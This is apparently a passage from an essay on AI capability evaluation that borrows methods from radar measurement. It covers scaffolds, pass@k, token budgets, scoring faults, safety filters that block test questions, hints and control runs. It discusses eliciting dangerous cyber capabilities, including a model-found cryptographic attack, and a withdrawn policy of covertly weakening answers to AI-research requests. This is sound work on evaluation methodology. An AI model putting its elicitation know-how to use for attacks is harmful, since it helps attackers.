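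The 29-point difference thus combines the effects of scaffold, budget and prompt, and it compares one simple setup with the best of many public entries. This makes it a poor estimate of the scaffold's own effect, but a reasonable lower bound on the simple setup's elicitation gap. Such a bound depends on how hard people have searched for better setups. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 well-tuned setups would outscore simple ones by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified (87% to 54%), but by only 11 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (66% to 55%). They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on Cybench.

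*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller average effects. The study covers 60,112 answers by six models to four safety tests, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and whether a model refuses the right requests. ReAct and a scaffold that added a critic to review each answer both lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points compared with a plain prompt.

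A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has the model work on each separately and combines the results. Three of the four tests were multiple-choice, and the parts usually reached the model without the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for five models, four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. In another experiment, every call contained the whole question, and the scaffold made almost no difference. The models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 to multiple-choice questions both with and without it, and 837 against 843 to open-ended ones. Switching the safety questions from multiple-choice to open-ended changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also had different graders.

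The contrast with GAIA is partly due to the tasks. A model can answer a question about social bias in a single reply, and in Gringras's ReAct runs it used a tool only 24% of the time. GAIA questions require searching the web and reading files, so the scaffold and its tools determine what information the model gets.

Averaging over models can hide large scaffold effects. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, changes that nearly cancel in an average over models. Similarly, in Starace's results, the two scaffolds with identical tools differ by only 3 points at Level 2 when averaged over the five models, despite large and opposite effects on Haiku and Gemini. An evaluator testing one model therefore can't infer from a small average effect that the scaffold matters little for that model.

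If scaffolds shift all models' scores up or down together, an evaluator could still trust the ranking. Starace cites *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) for the finding that rank order stays stable while scores shift. Ndzomga tested a narrower question, whether results on part of a benchmark can predict results on all of it. For each scaffold, Ndzomga used results from the other scaffolds to choose a subset of tasks, then used that subset to predict how agents with the held-out scaffold would do on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.92, compared with 0.95 when the agents' scaffold could also appear in the earlier data. The share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell more, from 0.90 to 0.65.

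This shows that a shorter test can rank agents under a new scaffold, but not that a model keeps its rank when its own scaffold changes. In Starace's Level 2 results, a different model leads under each scaffold: GPT-5.5 under ReAct, Opus under planner-actor-rater and Gemini under planner-then-executor. Opus would drop to third, though, if the interrupted runs counted as failures.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings under different scaffolds agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranges from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, to 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. The lower figure is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58, but no general rule about rankings holds for every benchmark.

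Small tests can also exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by 27 points across four scaffolds. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points higher on a second run than on the first, with nothing changed between them.

### Repeated attempts

The score also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

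pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

In practice the evaluator does not know p, and has to estimate pass@k from n attempts of which c succeeded. Imagine drawing k of the n attempts at random. The number of possible draws is C(n, k), and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the share of draws with at least one success:

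pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, because each draw is a fair trial of k attempts and the formula averages over all of them. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the function rises less steeply as p increases. With one success in ten attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 50%, while the substitution gives 41%. The estimator needs at least k attempts, so estimating pass@k for k greater than n requires extrapolation.

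To get pass@k for a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates it for each task and averages the results. The evaluator can't calculate it from the overall score alone, because models with the same overall score can differ in pass@k, as models A and B did in Access@5.

Temperature affects how much the extra attempts raise the score. At temperatures near zero they add almost nothing, at least on short questions. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but can make each one less reliable, so the best temperature for a single attempt may be too low for a hundred attempts.

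Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked and discard the failures, but a patient who receives ten different medical answers may be unable to tell which one is right. In that case, pass@10 greatly overstates how useful the model is to the patient.

### Larger budgets

An evaluator can also give each attempt more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with a single ReAct-style scaffold. They always set reasoning effort to high and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call to the model. When a run grew too long for the model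 to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older text with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

The table compares the budgets that evaluators usually allow with those in the study. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
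|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of its problems. Evaluators already allow large budgets on the two software benchmarks, so the study extended them by less than a factor of two, and the small gains there do not show that budget is unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July summary of this research, reports that performance on those two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, the budget grew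 more than 600-fold with almost no effect, so the models were not failing for lack of tokens.

These curves can never fall, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When they graded only the first or the last submission, success rates dropped on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Telling models which answers were right also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. For hacking or programming, where a model can try its solution and see whether it works, the score with feedback is probably more realistic.

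An evaluator with a fixed total budget has to choose between one long run and several short ones. Let p(b) be the chance that a run with b tokens solves a task. Spending a total of B tokens on a single run succeeds with probability p(B), and splitting them equally among k runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k

Suppose a run of ten million tokens has a 60% chance of success. If a run of one million tokens has a 20% chance, ten of them have an 89% chance of at least one success, so splitting the budget is better. If the shorter run has only a 5% chance, ten of them have a 40% chance, so the long run is better.

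In the study, splitting the full budget into ten short runs raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67% to 70%. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting helped only when the total budget exceeded about 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who reports pass@10 from short runs could therefore understate what these models can do with the same number of tokens.

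Budget affects scores most in cybersecurity tests. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described experiments with the security company Irregular in which each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. No model solved any of about 8% of AISI's tasks until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators usually allow far fewer tokens. Each run cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

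The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI measures this by the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops models before they can finish the tasks that would show a longer horizon. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

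Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same token limit from year to year will underestimate both the newest models and the speed of progress. This may not apply to every task, as AISI notes that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks does not keep improving with very large budgets.

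### A direction with no natural end

Unlike viewing angle, token budget has no fixed range that a test can cover. An engineer who turns a radar target through 360 degrees has covered every angle in that plane. Radar frequency has no such natural limit, but a designer can usually say which bands an opponent's radars use. The largest token budget depends only on what somebody is willing to pay, and a given sum buys more tokens as prices fall.

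A score mostly rises with the token budget, unlike a radar echo, which rises and falls as the target turns. One run of 50 million tokens also shows whether the model would have succeeded with 5 million or 20 million, unless the model paces itself according to the limit. It doesn't show how the model would do with a larger budget. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are only lower bounds.

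An example from July shows what a model can do beyond such a limit. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had examined HAWK for two years. The attack cut the estimated work needed to break its smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. Finding and checking the attack took around 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage, as much as 10,000 of AISI's average 50-million-token runs.

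Besides a large budget, the configuration included several copies of the model working together, access to published research and mathematical software, and occasional advice from a researcher on how to organise the work. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A single copy tested with a budget of a few dollars would very probably have failed. The result shows what the model could do at that price, but not how often such an effort would succeed, because Anthropic selected it as one of its strongest.

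In a second project, a larger budget was not enough, and the prompt also had to change. Anthropic asked the same model to improve the best attacks on simplified versions of AES, a widely used encryption method. In the first runs, the model found nothing and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so do not try, and later refused to let it switch to an easier target. After about a billion tokens of output, the model produced an attack on a seven-round version of the ten-round cipher that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

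## How much of the change comes from the test equipment?

A score can change even when the model does nothing differently. The program that marks the answers may misread them, the software may crash, a safety filter may stop a question from reaching the model, or the scaffold may give part of the answer away. Radar engineers have a similar problem, because they have to mount an aircraft on a support to measure it, and the support also reflects radar.

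### Measuring the empty range

*Radar Cross Section Measurements* (Dybdal, 1986), a review for the US Air Force, describes the usual target supports. Threads like fishing line hold very light targets, and columns of low-density foam hold heavier ones. For targets heavier still, engineers use a tilted metal column shaped to reflect little energy back to the radar. The walls and floor of the test range also reflect, and some of the radar's signal leaks directly from the transmitter into the receiver.

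Engineers remove all this by measuring the range without the target and subtracting the result. They have to subtract the fields, including their phases, because the background interferes with the target's echo. For example, the target's echo might have amplitude 2 and the background amplitude 1. If the two arrive in step, the total amplitude is 3 and the power is 9. If they arrive half a cycle apart, the total amplitude is 1 and the power is 1. Subtracting the background's power of 1 would leave 8 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the target's true power is 4. Subtracting the amplitudes with their signs gives the correct amplitude of 2 in both cases.

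Cote (1993), in *RL/ERCT Automated Swept-Angle Bistatic Measurement System*, describes an indoor range at a US Air Force laboratory and works out what the subtraction leaves behind. In simplified notation:

With the target: E₁ = S + B′ + M

Without it: E₀ = B

Difference: E₁ − E₀ = S + M + (B′ − B)

S is the target's echo and B is the background of the empty range. B′ is the background with the target in place, which differs from B because the target shadows part of the wall behind it. M is energy that bounces between the target and its surroundings. The difference equals S only if M and B′ − B are small, so the method works only if the target barely changes the background. Engineers can help by putting thicker absorbing material on the wall and mounting the target well above the machinery that turns it.

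Even so, some error remains. In *Proposed Uncertainty Analysis for RCS Measurements* (1994), Wittmann, Francis and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, consider a thorough calculation of the interaction between target and support impractical. For background that survives the subtraction, they give a worst-case error in decibels of −20·log₁₀(1 − N/S), where N is the amplitude of the leftover background and S is the amplitude of the echo. The error is therefore largest for weak echoes. It is 0.9 dB when N is a tenth of S, and 6 dB, a factor of four in power, when N is half of S.

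### A sphere of known echo

After the subtraction, the result is still in the receiver's units. Engineers convert it by measuring a metal sphere on the same range. They calculate the sphere's true echo from theory and divide it by the measured value to get the conversion factor. According to Dybdal, they choose a sphere because it needs no careful alignment and its echo is weak enough to reveal errors in the background.

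Cote measures the empty range, then the sphere, then the empty range again. The two empty measurements should agree to within about 10% in amplitude and 10 degrees in phase over most angles. Cote then measures the target, and the empty range once more. Cote generally subtracts this last empty measurement, because removing a target disturbs the range less than setting it up. Cote repeats the sphere check at the end of the session and, if it fails, has to redo the whole session.

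An evaluator of AI models could follow the same steps. The equivalent of measuring the empty range is to run the full test with the model replaced by something that cannot do the tasks, such as a program that always gives the same answer. Any points it earns come from the equipment. No model can serve as the sphere, because no theory predicts a model's score. But the evaluator can give the scoring program answers known to be right or wrong, in many different formats, and check that it marks them correctly. The evaluator could also run a fixed set of tasks on the same model at the start and end of the evaluation to see whether anything had drifted.

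Subtracting scores is less straightforward. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25%. If a model scores 70%, subtracting 25 points leaves 45%, which understates what it knows because it doesn't need luck on the questions it can answer. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70% gives k = 60%. Other kinds of help have no such formula, so the evaluator has to compare results task by task.

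### Replies that the scorer cannot read

Karmakar and Chatterjee provide an extreme example of a scoring fault. They tested five small models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, using five different prompts. One prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The scoring program took the first character of each reply as the answer, so it marked replies that began with "The" or "Let" as wrong even if they reached the right answer.

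Karmakar and Chatterjee then scored the same replies in two other ways. In the first, a program searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer". In the second, they added "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and made the model supply a single letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Average of the four other prompts | Reasoning prompt, first character | Reasoning prompt, text search | Reasoning prompt, forced letter |
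|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2 | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7 | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

Changing the scoring raised the average by 61 points with the text search and 67 with the forced letter. The search did poorly on Qwen because some of Qwen's replies got stuck repeating the same text, which caused errors in the program's scoring.

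All five models scored below the 25% that guessing would give, which is a warning sign. The same sign casts doubt on other results in this audit. The largest gap between prompts was 92 points, for a DeepSeek model classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Its worst score was therefore at most 8%, where guessing would give about 50%. Unreadable replies are the most likely explanation, and they may also account for some of the 50-point gap that the audit found for Mistral-7B on the same test.

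Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When they used another language model to judge the answers, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

Scoring probably does not explain everything, though. In Faghih and colleagues' experiment with repeated samples, where the scoring stayed fixed, changing the wording usually changed the outcome more often than repeating the same wording did. A scorer that penalizes a certain format should penalize it under both wordings, unless the new wording also changes the format of the reply. Hua's argument is therefore stronger against the early experiments, which altered the layout and answer labels, than against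 this one.

A language model that acts as judge can make mistakes, so it needs testing on known answers too. A badly formatted reply is sometimes a real failure. If a company feeds the reply into another program that cannot read it, the correct answer inside is useless to the company, although an attacker could still read it directly.

Answer format may also have influenced the GAIA results. Starace used GAIA's official scorer, with no language model as judge. In planner-then-executor, the planner has to restate the required format, and in planner-actor-rater, the rater has to check it. Part of these scaffolds' advantage over ReAct could come from formatting answers correctly rather than finding more correct ones.

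### Runs that a software fault cut short

The software fault in Starace's study began when a Claude model tried to open a web page whose address the scaffold had already trimmed from the working text. Anthropic's server replied with an error code that Anthropic's published software library did not recognise. The library failed, the server rejected the next request, and the attempt ended. Starace patched the library, but some attempts still ended early. The fault affected 314 records, all from Claude models using the two planning scaffolds.

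The effect on the results depends on how one counts the lost attempts. The percentages below for Claude Opus 4.7 are calculated from Starace's counts.

| Level and scaffold | Lost attempts | Lost attempts count as failures | Left out | Count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, ReAct | 0 of 258 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Level 2, planner-actor-rater | 43 of 258 | 70 | 84 | 86 |
| Level 2, planner-then-executor | 53 of 258 | 66 | 82 | 86 |
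| Level 1, ReAct | 0 of 159 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Level 1, planner-actor-rater | 9 of 159 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| Level 1, planner-then-executor | 25 of 159 | 70 | 84 | 86 |

Leaving out the lost attempts widens the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 14 to 28 points at Level 2, but narrows it from 13 to 3 points at Level 1.

Leaving out the lost attempts is reasonable only if they were much like the others, and they may not have been. The fault occurred after the scaffold had trimmed earlier text, which happens in long attempts, and long attempts may involve harder questions. If so, the 84% and 82% are too high. The columns that count the lost attempts as failures or as successes do not depend on this assumption. They show that at Level 2 both planning scaffolds beat ReAct, with planner-actor-rater ahead by 14 to 31 points. At Level 1 they do not show which scaffold is best.

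Starace also repeated the analysis using only questions that every combination of model and scaffold had completed at least once. The Level 2 gap for Opus stayed near 14 points, but Starace still counted interrupted attempts as failures, so we can't tell from this result which correction is right.

### Filters between the tester and the model

Anthropic's content filter also blocked 28 replies in the GAIA study, all to two questions. One asked for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson single. Filters had a much larger effect in tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

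Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5 has the same weights (learned parameters) as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Fable 5 adds classifiers, programs that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, or developing leading AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier flags. Most evaluators instead connect their own software to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that in this setup a flagged request is refused unless the evaluator has arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer it.

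At first, Anthropic handled requests about developing leading AI models differently. Its original text, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz), said that safeguards invisible to users would limit the model on these requests, for example by altering the prompt. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a test of AI research skills could consist almost entirely of such requests, and the evaluator would have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's own.

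After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give evaluators who connect their own software a reason for each refusal.

Visible blocks still leave the evaluator with a choice. Let r be the share of questions blocked, a Fable 5's accuracy on the rest, and o Opus 4.8's accuracy on the blocked ones. Then

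Score with blocks counted as failures = (1 − r)·a

Score with Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions = (1 − r)·a + r·o

The testing company Vals AI published both figures for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They were 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place, and 93.18%, which put it second. If the filter blocked the same questions in both cases, the 37.6-point difference is r·o, the part that Opus 4.8 contributed. Since o cannot exceed 1, the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it received was between 89% and 100%. We don't know how it would have done on the others. The choice hardly mattered outside the flagged subjects, and on Vals AI's overall index the two scores were 74.92% and 75.14%.

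Another solution is to compare models only on tasks that the filter let through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 solved 22.8% of those tasks, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The comparison is fair for those tasks but leaves out many of the subjects in which the model could be most dangerous. Separating the tasks also took some work, because Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a log rather than in the answer.

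The filter can also change between tests. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Its score on BridgeBench, a debugging test, then fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026), citing a report in Decrypt, notes that only three of the twelve tasks reached the model and that the benchmark scored the rest as zero. Three perfect results and nine zeros would average 25, so Fable 5 may have debugged as well as before. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a smaller drop on the company's software engineering test, of about 10 points to 54.8%, and also attributes it to the new classifier.

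Whether to test a model with its filter on depends on what the score is for. DeepLearning.AI objects that a score measured without the filter describes a model the public cannot use, which matters to a customer. But someone estimating the most harm an attacker could do needs to know what the model can do without the filter, in case the attacker gets past it.

### Help from the scaffold

The test itself can supply part of the answer. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Many people who could not answer without the options can find the answer by elimination. Correcting for random guessing would not remove this effect, because elimination gives them a much better than one-in-four chance of being right.

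Feedback can have a similar effect. A program that guesses at random on a four-option question, using feedback to rule out wrong answers, will find the right one within four tries. Humanity's Last Exam includes some multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain McFadyen and colleagues found there with feedback could come from eliminating options.

Hints and worked examples are harder to judge. On a strict view, elicitation may add only general help, such as more time, common tools or an instruction to check the work. Anything specific to the task is teaching, and the resulting score reflects what the evaluator knows as well as what the model can do. On a broader view, it doesn't matter where the ability comes from, so if an attacker could find a worked example online and paste it into the prompt, an evaluator should do the same.

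In Anthropic's AES experiment, the researcher told the model not to treat the problem as impossible. This is allowed under both views because the instruction contained no cryptography. A hint written from the answer key is allowed under neither, and the views differ on whether to allow a published example of a similar attack. For a safety test, the broader view seems right as long as an attacker could obtain the same help. For comparing two models, the stricter view is often more useful.

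The amount of information in a hint offers one way to measure the difference. Suppose an evaluator who knows the solution picks the most useful of m possible hints for each task. Someone who doesn't know the solution could pick one at random and would choose the same hint with probability 1/m. Therefore

P(success with a random hint) ≥ P(success with the chosen hint) / m

Suppose an evaluator chooses one of eight general hints, such as "look for a reused password", and the model succeeds 40% of the time with it. A hint picked at random from the eight would then succeed at least 5% of the time. An attacker who can recognise success could try all eight and do at least as well as the evaluator, so choosing from a short list of hints that anyone could write helps no more than a few extra attempts would. But a hint that contains the password is one of billions of equally plausible hints, too many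 for anyone to find it by trying them all.

Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. Counting words would be a poor substitute for this judgment, because a ten-word hint may contain an idea that took an expert years to find, while a long software manual may contain very little about the task.

An evaluator can check how worked examples affect a model's score by keeping their layout but replacing the correct answers with wrong ones. If the score stays the same, the examples were mainly showing the model what kind of reply to give. If it falls, the correct answers mattered, although the wrong ones may also have misled the model.

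### Control runs

An evaluator can check whether the scaffold is supplying the answers by running it with a weak model. Starace's results include a rough version of this control. On Level 2, switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor raised Opus's score but lowered Haiku's. If the scaffold or its search tool had been supplying finished answers, Haiku's score should have risen too. Planner-actor-rater raised both models' scores, which is inconclusive because the scaffold may have supplied some of the answers or may have helped both models use abilities they already had.

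A high score from a weak model is strong evidence that the score comes largely from the test equipment. A low score is weaker evidence that the equipment contributes little, because the weak model may be unable to use the help, such as a search result that describes a method it cannot follow. The equipment may add more to the score of a model that can use it, which in Cote's terms means that putting the target in place has changed the background.

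The evaluator should therefore also run the strong model without the hints, with the same tools and budget. Two hypothetical scaffolds show how the controls work together.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Either scaffold without hints | 5% | 40% |
| Scaffold A with hints | 50% | 60% |
| Scaffold B with hints | 7% | 60% |

The strong model gains 20 points from the hints in both cases. In scaffold A, the hints raise even the weak model to 50%, so they must contain much of the solution. In scaffold B, they help only the strong model, which was already fairly capable. Those hints seem more likely to be drawing out an ability it already had, although they might still teach something that only the strong model can understand.

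Swapping parts between models can help show where the change comes from. In planner-then-executor, one model could write the plan and another carry it out. Starace used the same model for both and left mixed pairs out of the study. If Haiku did nearly as well as Opus when working from Opus's plans, most of the difficulty would lie in the planning. Swapping in a plan written by the evaluator could similarly show how much of the solution that plan gives away.

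Evaluators need a separate control for search when the answers are online, as they are for the GAIA questions Starace used. Starace argues that if models had simply memorised the answers, scores should depend on how much computation went into training rather than on the scaffold, but models could still have looked the answers up during the test. An evaluator could check the logs of the original runs for visits to pages that contain the benchmark, then block those pages and run the test again.

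## Why do finitely many angles suffice in radar, and does the reason carry over to prompts?

A radar target can be viewed from infinitely many angles, but a finite set of measurements is enough because the echo from a target of known size cannot change with angle faster than a known rate. An evaluator who has tried a few hundred prompts would need a similar limit to draw firm conclusions about untested prompts.

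### The decorrelation angle

The decorrelation angle is the rotation after which a target's echo has changed enough to count as a new look. Sjöberg derives it for a row of n equal reflectors, a distance Δx apart, with total length L = nΔx. Adding their echoes, as in the case of two reflectors, gives

σ = σ₀ · sin²(2πL·sin θ/λ) / sin²(2πΔx·sin θ/λ)

The echo is strongest at θ = 0 and first vanishes when 2πL·sin θ/λ = π. For small angles, this gives a decorrelation angle, in radians, of

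Δθ = λ/(2L)

At this angle, the round trip to one end of the row is a full wavelength longer than to the other. Each reflector in the nearer half then has a partner in the farther half whose echo travels half a wavelength more, so the two echoes cancel.

For a 10 m target at 10 GHz, Δθ is 0.03/20 = 0.0015 radians, or 0.086°. Sjöberg's slide gives 0.86°, but this is a slip, since the slide's flight time of 225 milliseconds matches the smaller angle. A full circle therefore holds 2π/0.0015, or about 4,200, independent looks at a target that is 10 m wide from every side. A single row of reflectors gives only about 2,700, because it looks short when seen nearly end-on. If the radar can also look from above and below, the same spacing gives 4π/0.0015², or about 5.6 million looks.

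### Why a finite grid is enough

An engineer can use the decorrelation angle to tell when a new measurement adds information, but it does not by itself rule out surprises between measurements. For that, engineers rely on a result from 1987. Bucci and Franceschetti's *On the spatial bandwidth of scattered fields* showed that the field a target scatters is almost band-limited.

Any smooth field on a circle is a sum of harmonics,

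F(θ) = Σ c_m·e^(jmθ)

where harmonic m goes through m cycles in a full turn. The field is band-limited if it contains no harmonics above some number N. It then has only 2N + 1 unknown coefficients, from −N to N. Measurements at 2N + 1 evenly spaced angles give enough equations to find them all, and the coefficients give the field at every other angle.

The size of the target determines N. Suppose the target fits inside a circle of radius a. As a receiver moves around it, the distance to any reflecting point changes by at most a metres per radian, so the phase of that point's echo changes by at most

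W = 2πa/λ

radians per radian. Harmonics much faster than W contribute almost nothing. For a radius of 5 m and a wavelength of 3 cm, W is about 1,047. In an ordinary radar the transmitter moves with the receiver, which doubles the rate to about 2,094. The engineer therefore needs about 2 × 2,094 + 1 = 4,189 measurements, in agreement with the count from the decorrelation angle.

The field is only "almost" band-limited because the harmonics above the limit are very small but not zero. *Degrees of Freedom and Sampling Representation of Electromagnetic Fields* (Bucci and Migliore, 2024) explains that the error from dropping them falls steeply once N passes the limit. For a large target, a slightly finer grid is enough, and the number of extra measurements depends only on the logarithm of the required precision. In the 10 m example, keeping harmonics up to 5% past the limit leaves out much less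 than a thousandth of a single reflector's echo.

Bucci and Franceschetti (1989), in *On the degrees of freedom of scattered fields*, connected this to measurement error. Measurements can't distinguish two fields that differ by less than the error, so a finite number of values can describe the field as accurately as anyone can measure it. They showed that this number is practically the same as the number of points in the grid.

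These counts assume that the radar records both the strength and the phase of the echo. If it records only power, the grid must be twice as fine, because power is the field multiplied by its complex conjugate, and a field with harmonics up to N gives a product with harmonics up to 2N. The 10 m target then needs about 8,400 measurements, 0.043° apart.

A finer grid also limits how high an unmeasured peak can be. Let K be the highest harmonic in the power and P its highest value. By a classical inequality for sums of harmonics, the power at a small angle δ from the peak is at least P·cos(Kδ). With M evenly spaced measurements, one of them lies within π/M of the peak, so

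P ≤ (highest measured power) / cos(πK/M)

This holds when M is greater than 2K. In the example K is about 4,190, so with 16,800 measurements the true peak is at most 1.41 times the highest measured value, or 1.5 dB above it. A safety evaluator would like to bound a model's best score in the same way.

### What the radar result relies on

The result depends on four things:

- The engineer knows the space of angles. Directions lie on a circle or a sphere, so there is an agreed distance between any two of them and a grid can cover them all.
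- The engineer knows the target's size. Bucci and Migliore list its dimensions, shape and position as the information needed in advance.
- The law is linear. The field is a sum of contributions from currents on the target, so the sum cannot contain faster harmonics than its parts do.
- The target stays the same from one measurement to the next.

### Distances between prompts

There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Counting changed words can mislead, because changing one word may reverse the meaning and a complete rewrite may preserve it. One candidate is the distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

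Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used this distance to measure something close to a decorrelation angle. They had searched automatically for better instructions for the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on three tasks. For all the prompts found along the way, they compared the difference in accuracy with the distance between embeddings, using a tool from geology called the semivariogram:

γ(d) = ½ · average of (S(p) − S(q))²

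The average is over pairs of prompts p and q at distance d, and S is the measured score. If nearby prompts have similar scores, γ starts low and rises with distance until it levels off at a distance called the range. Beyond the range, knowing one prompt's score is almost no help in predicting the other's.

Accuracy did depend on distance. For labelling items in financial documents, the range was about four times as long as for the other two tasks, writing financial formulas and operating everyday apps. An evaluator could therefore space prompts more widely on the labelling task and still cover the same region.

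But the range is a much weaker guide than λ/(2L). An engineer can calculate the decorrelation angle before taking a measurement, whereas Zhu and colleagues had to test many prompts on each task to find the range. Another embedding model might give a different range. The prompts also came from a search for high scores, which probably explored some regions much more thoroughly than others. Most importantly, the semivariogram is an average, so a few pairs of nearby prompts can still have very different scores.

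Other work suggests that such pairs exist. In *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024), prompts with similar embeddings usually scored alike, but slight changes made a large difference near the boundary between good and bad regions. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) calls a prompt "sharp" if it works well but a paraphrase does much worse, and proposes a search method that avoids such prompts. That helps someone who needs a dependable prompt, but an evaluator looking for the best score has to find the sharp ones too.

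### How fast can a score change?

Even with an agreed way to measure the distance between prompts, an evaluator would need a limit on how much a score can change between nearby prompts. In radar, the target's size limits how much the echo can change over a small change in angle. A model's size does not limit changes in its score this way, and nobody has found another quantity that does.

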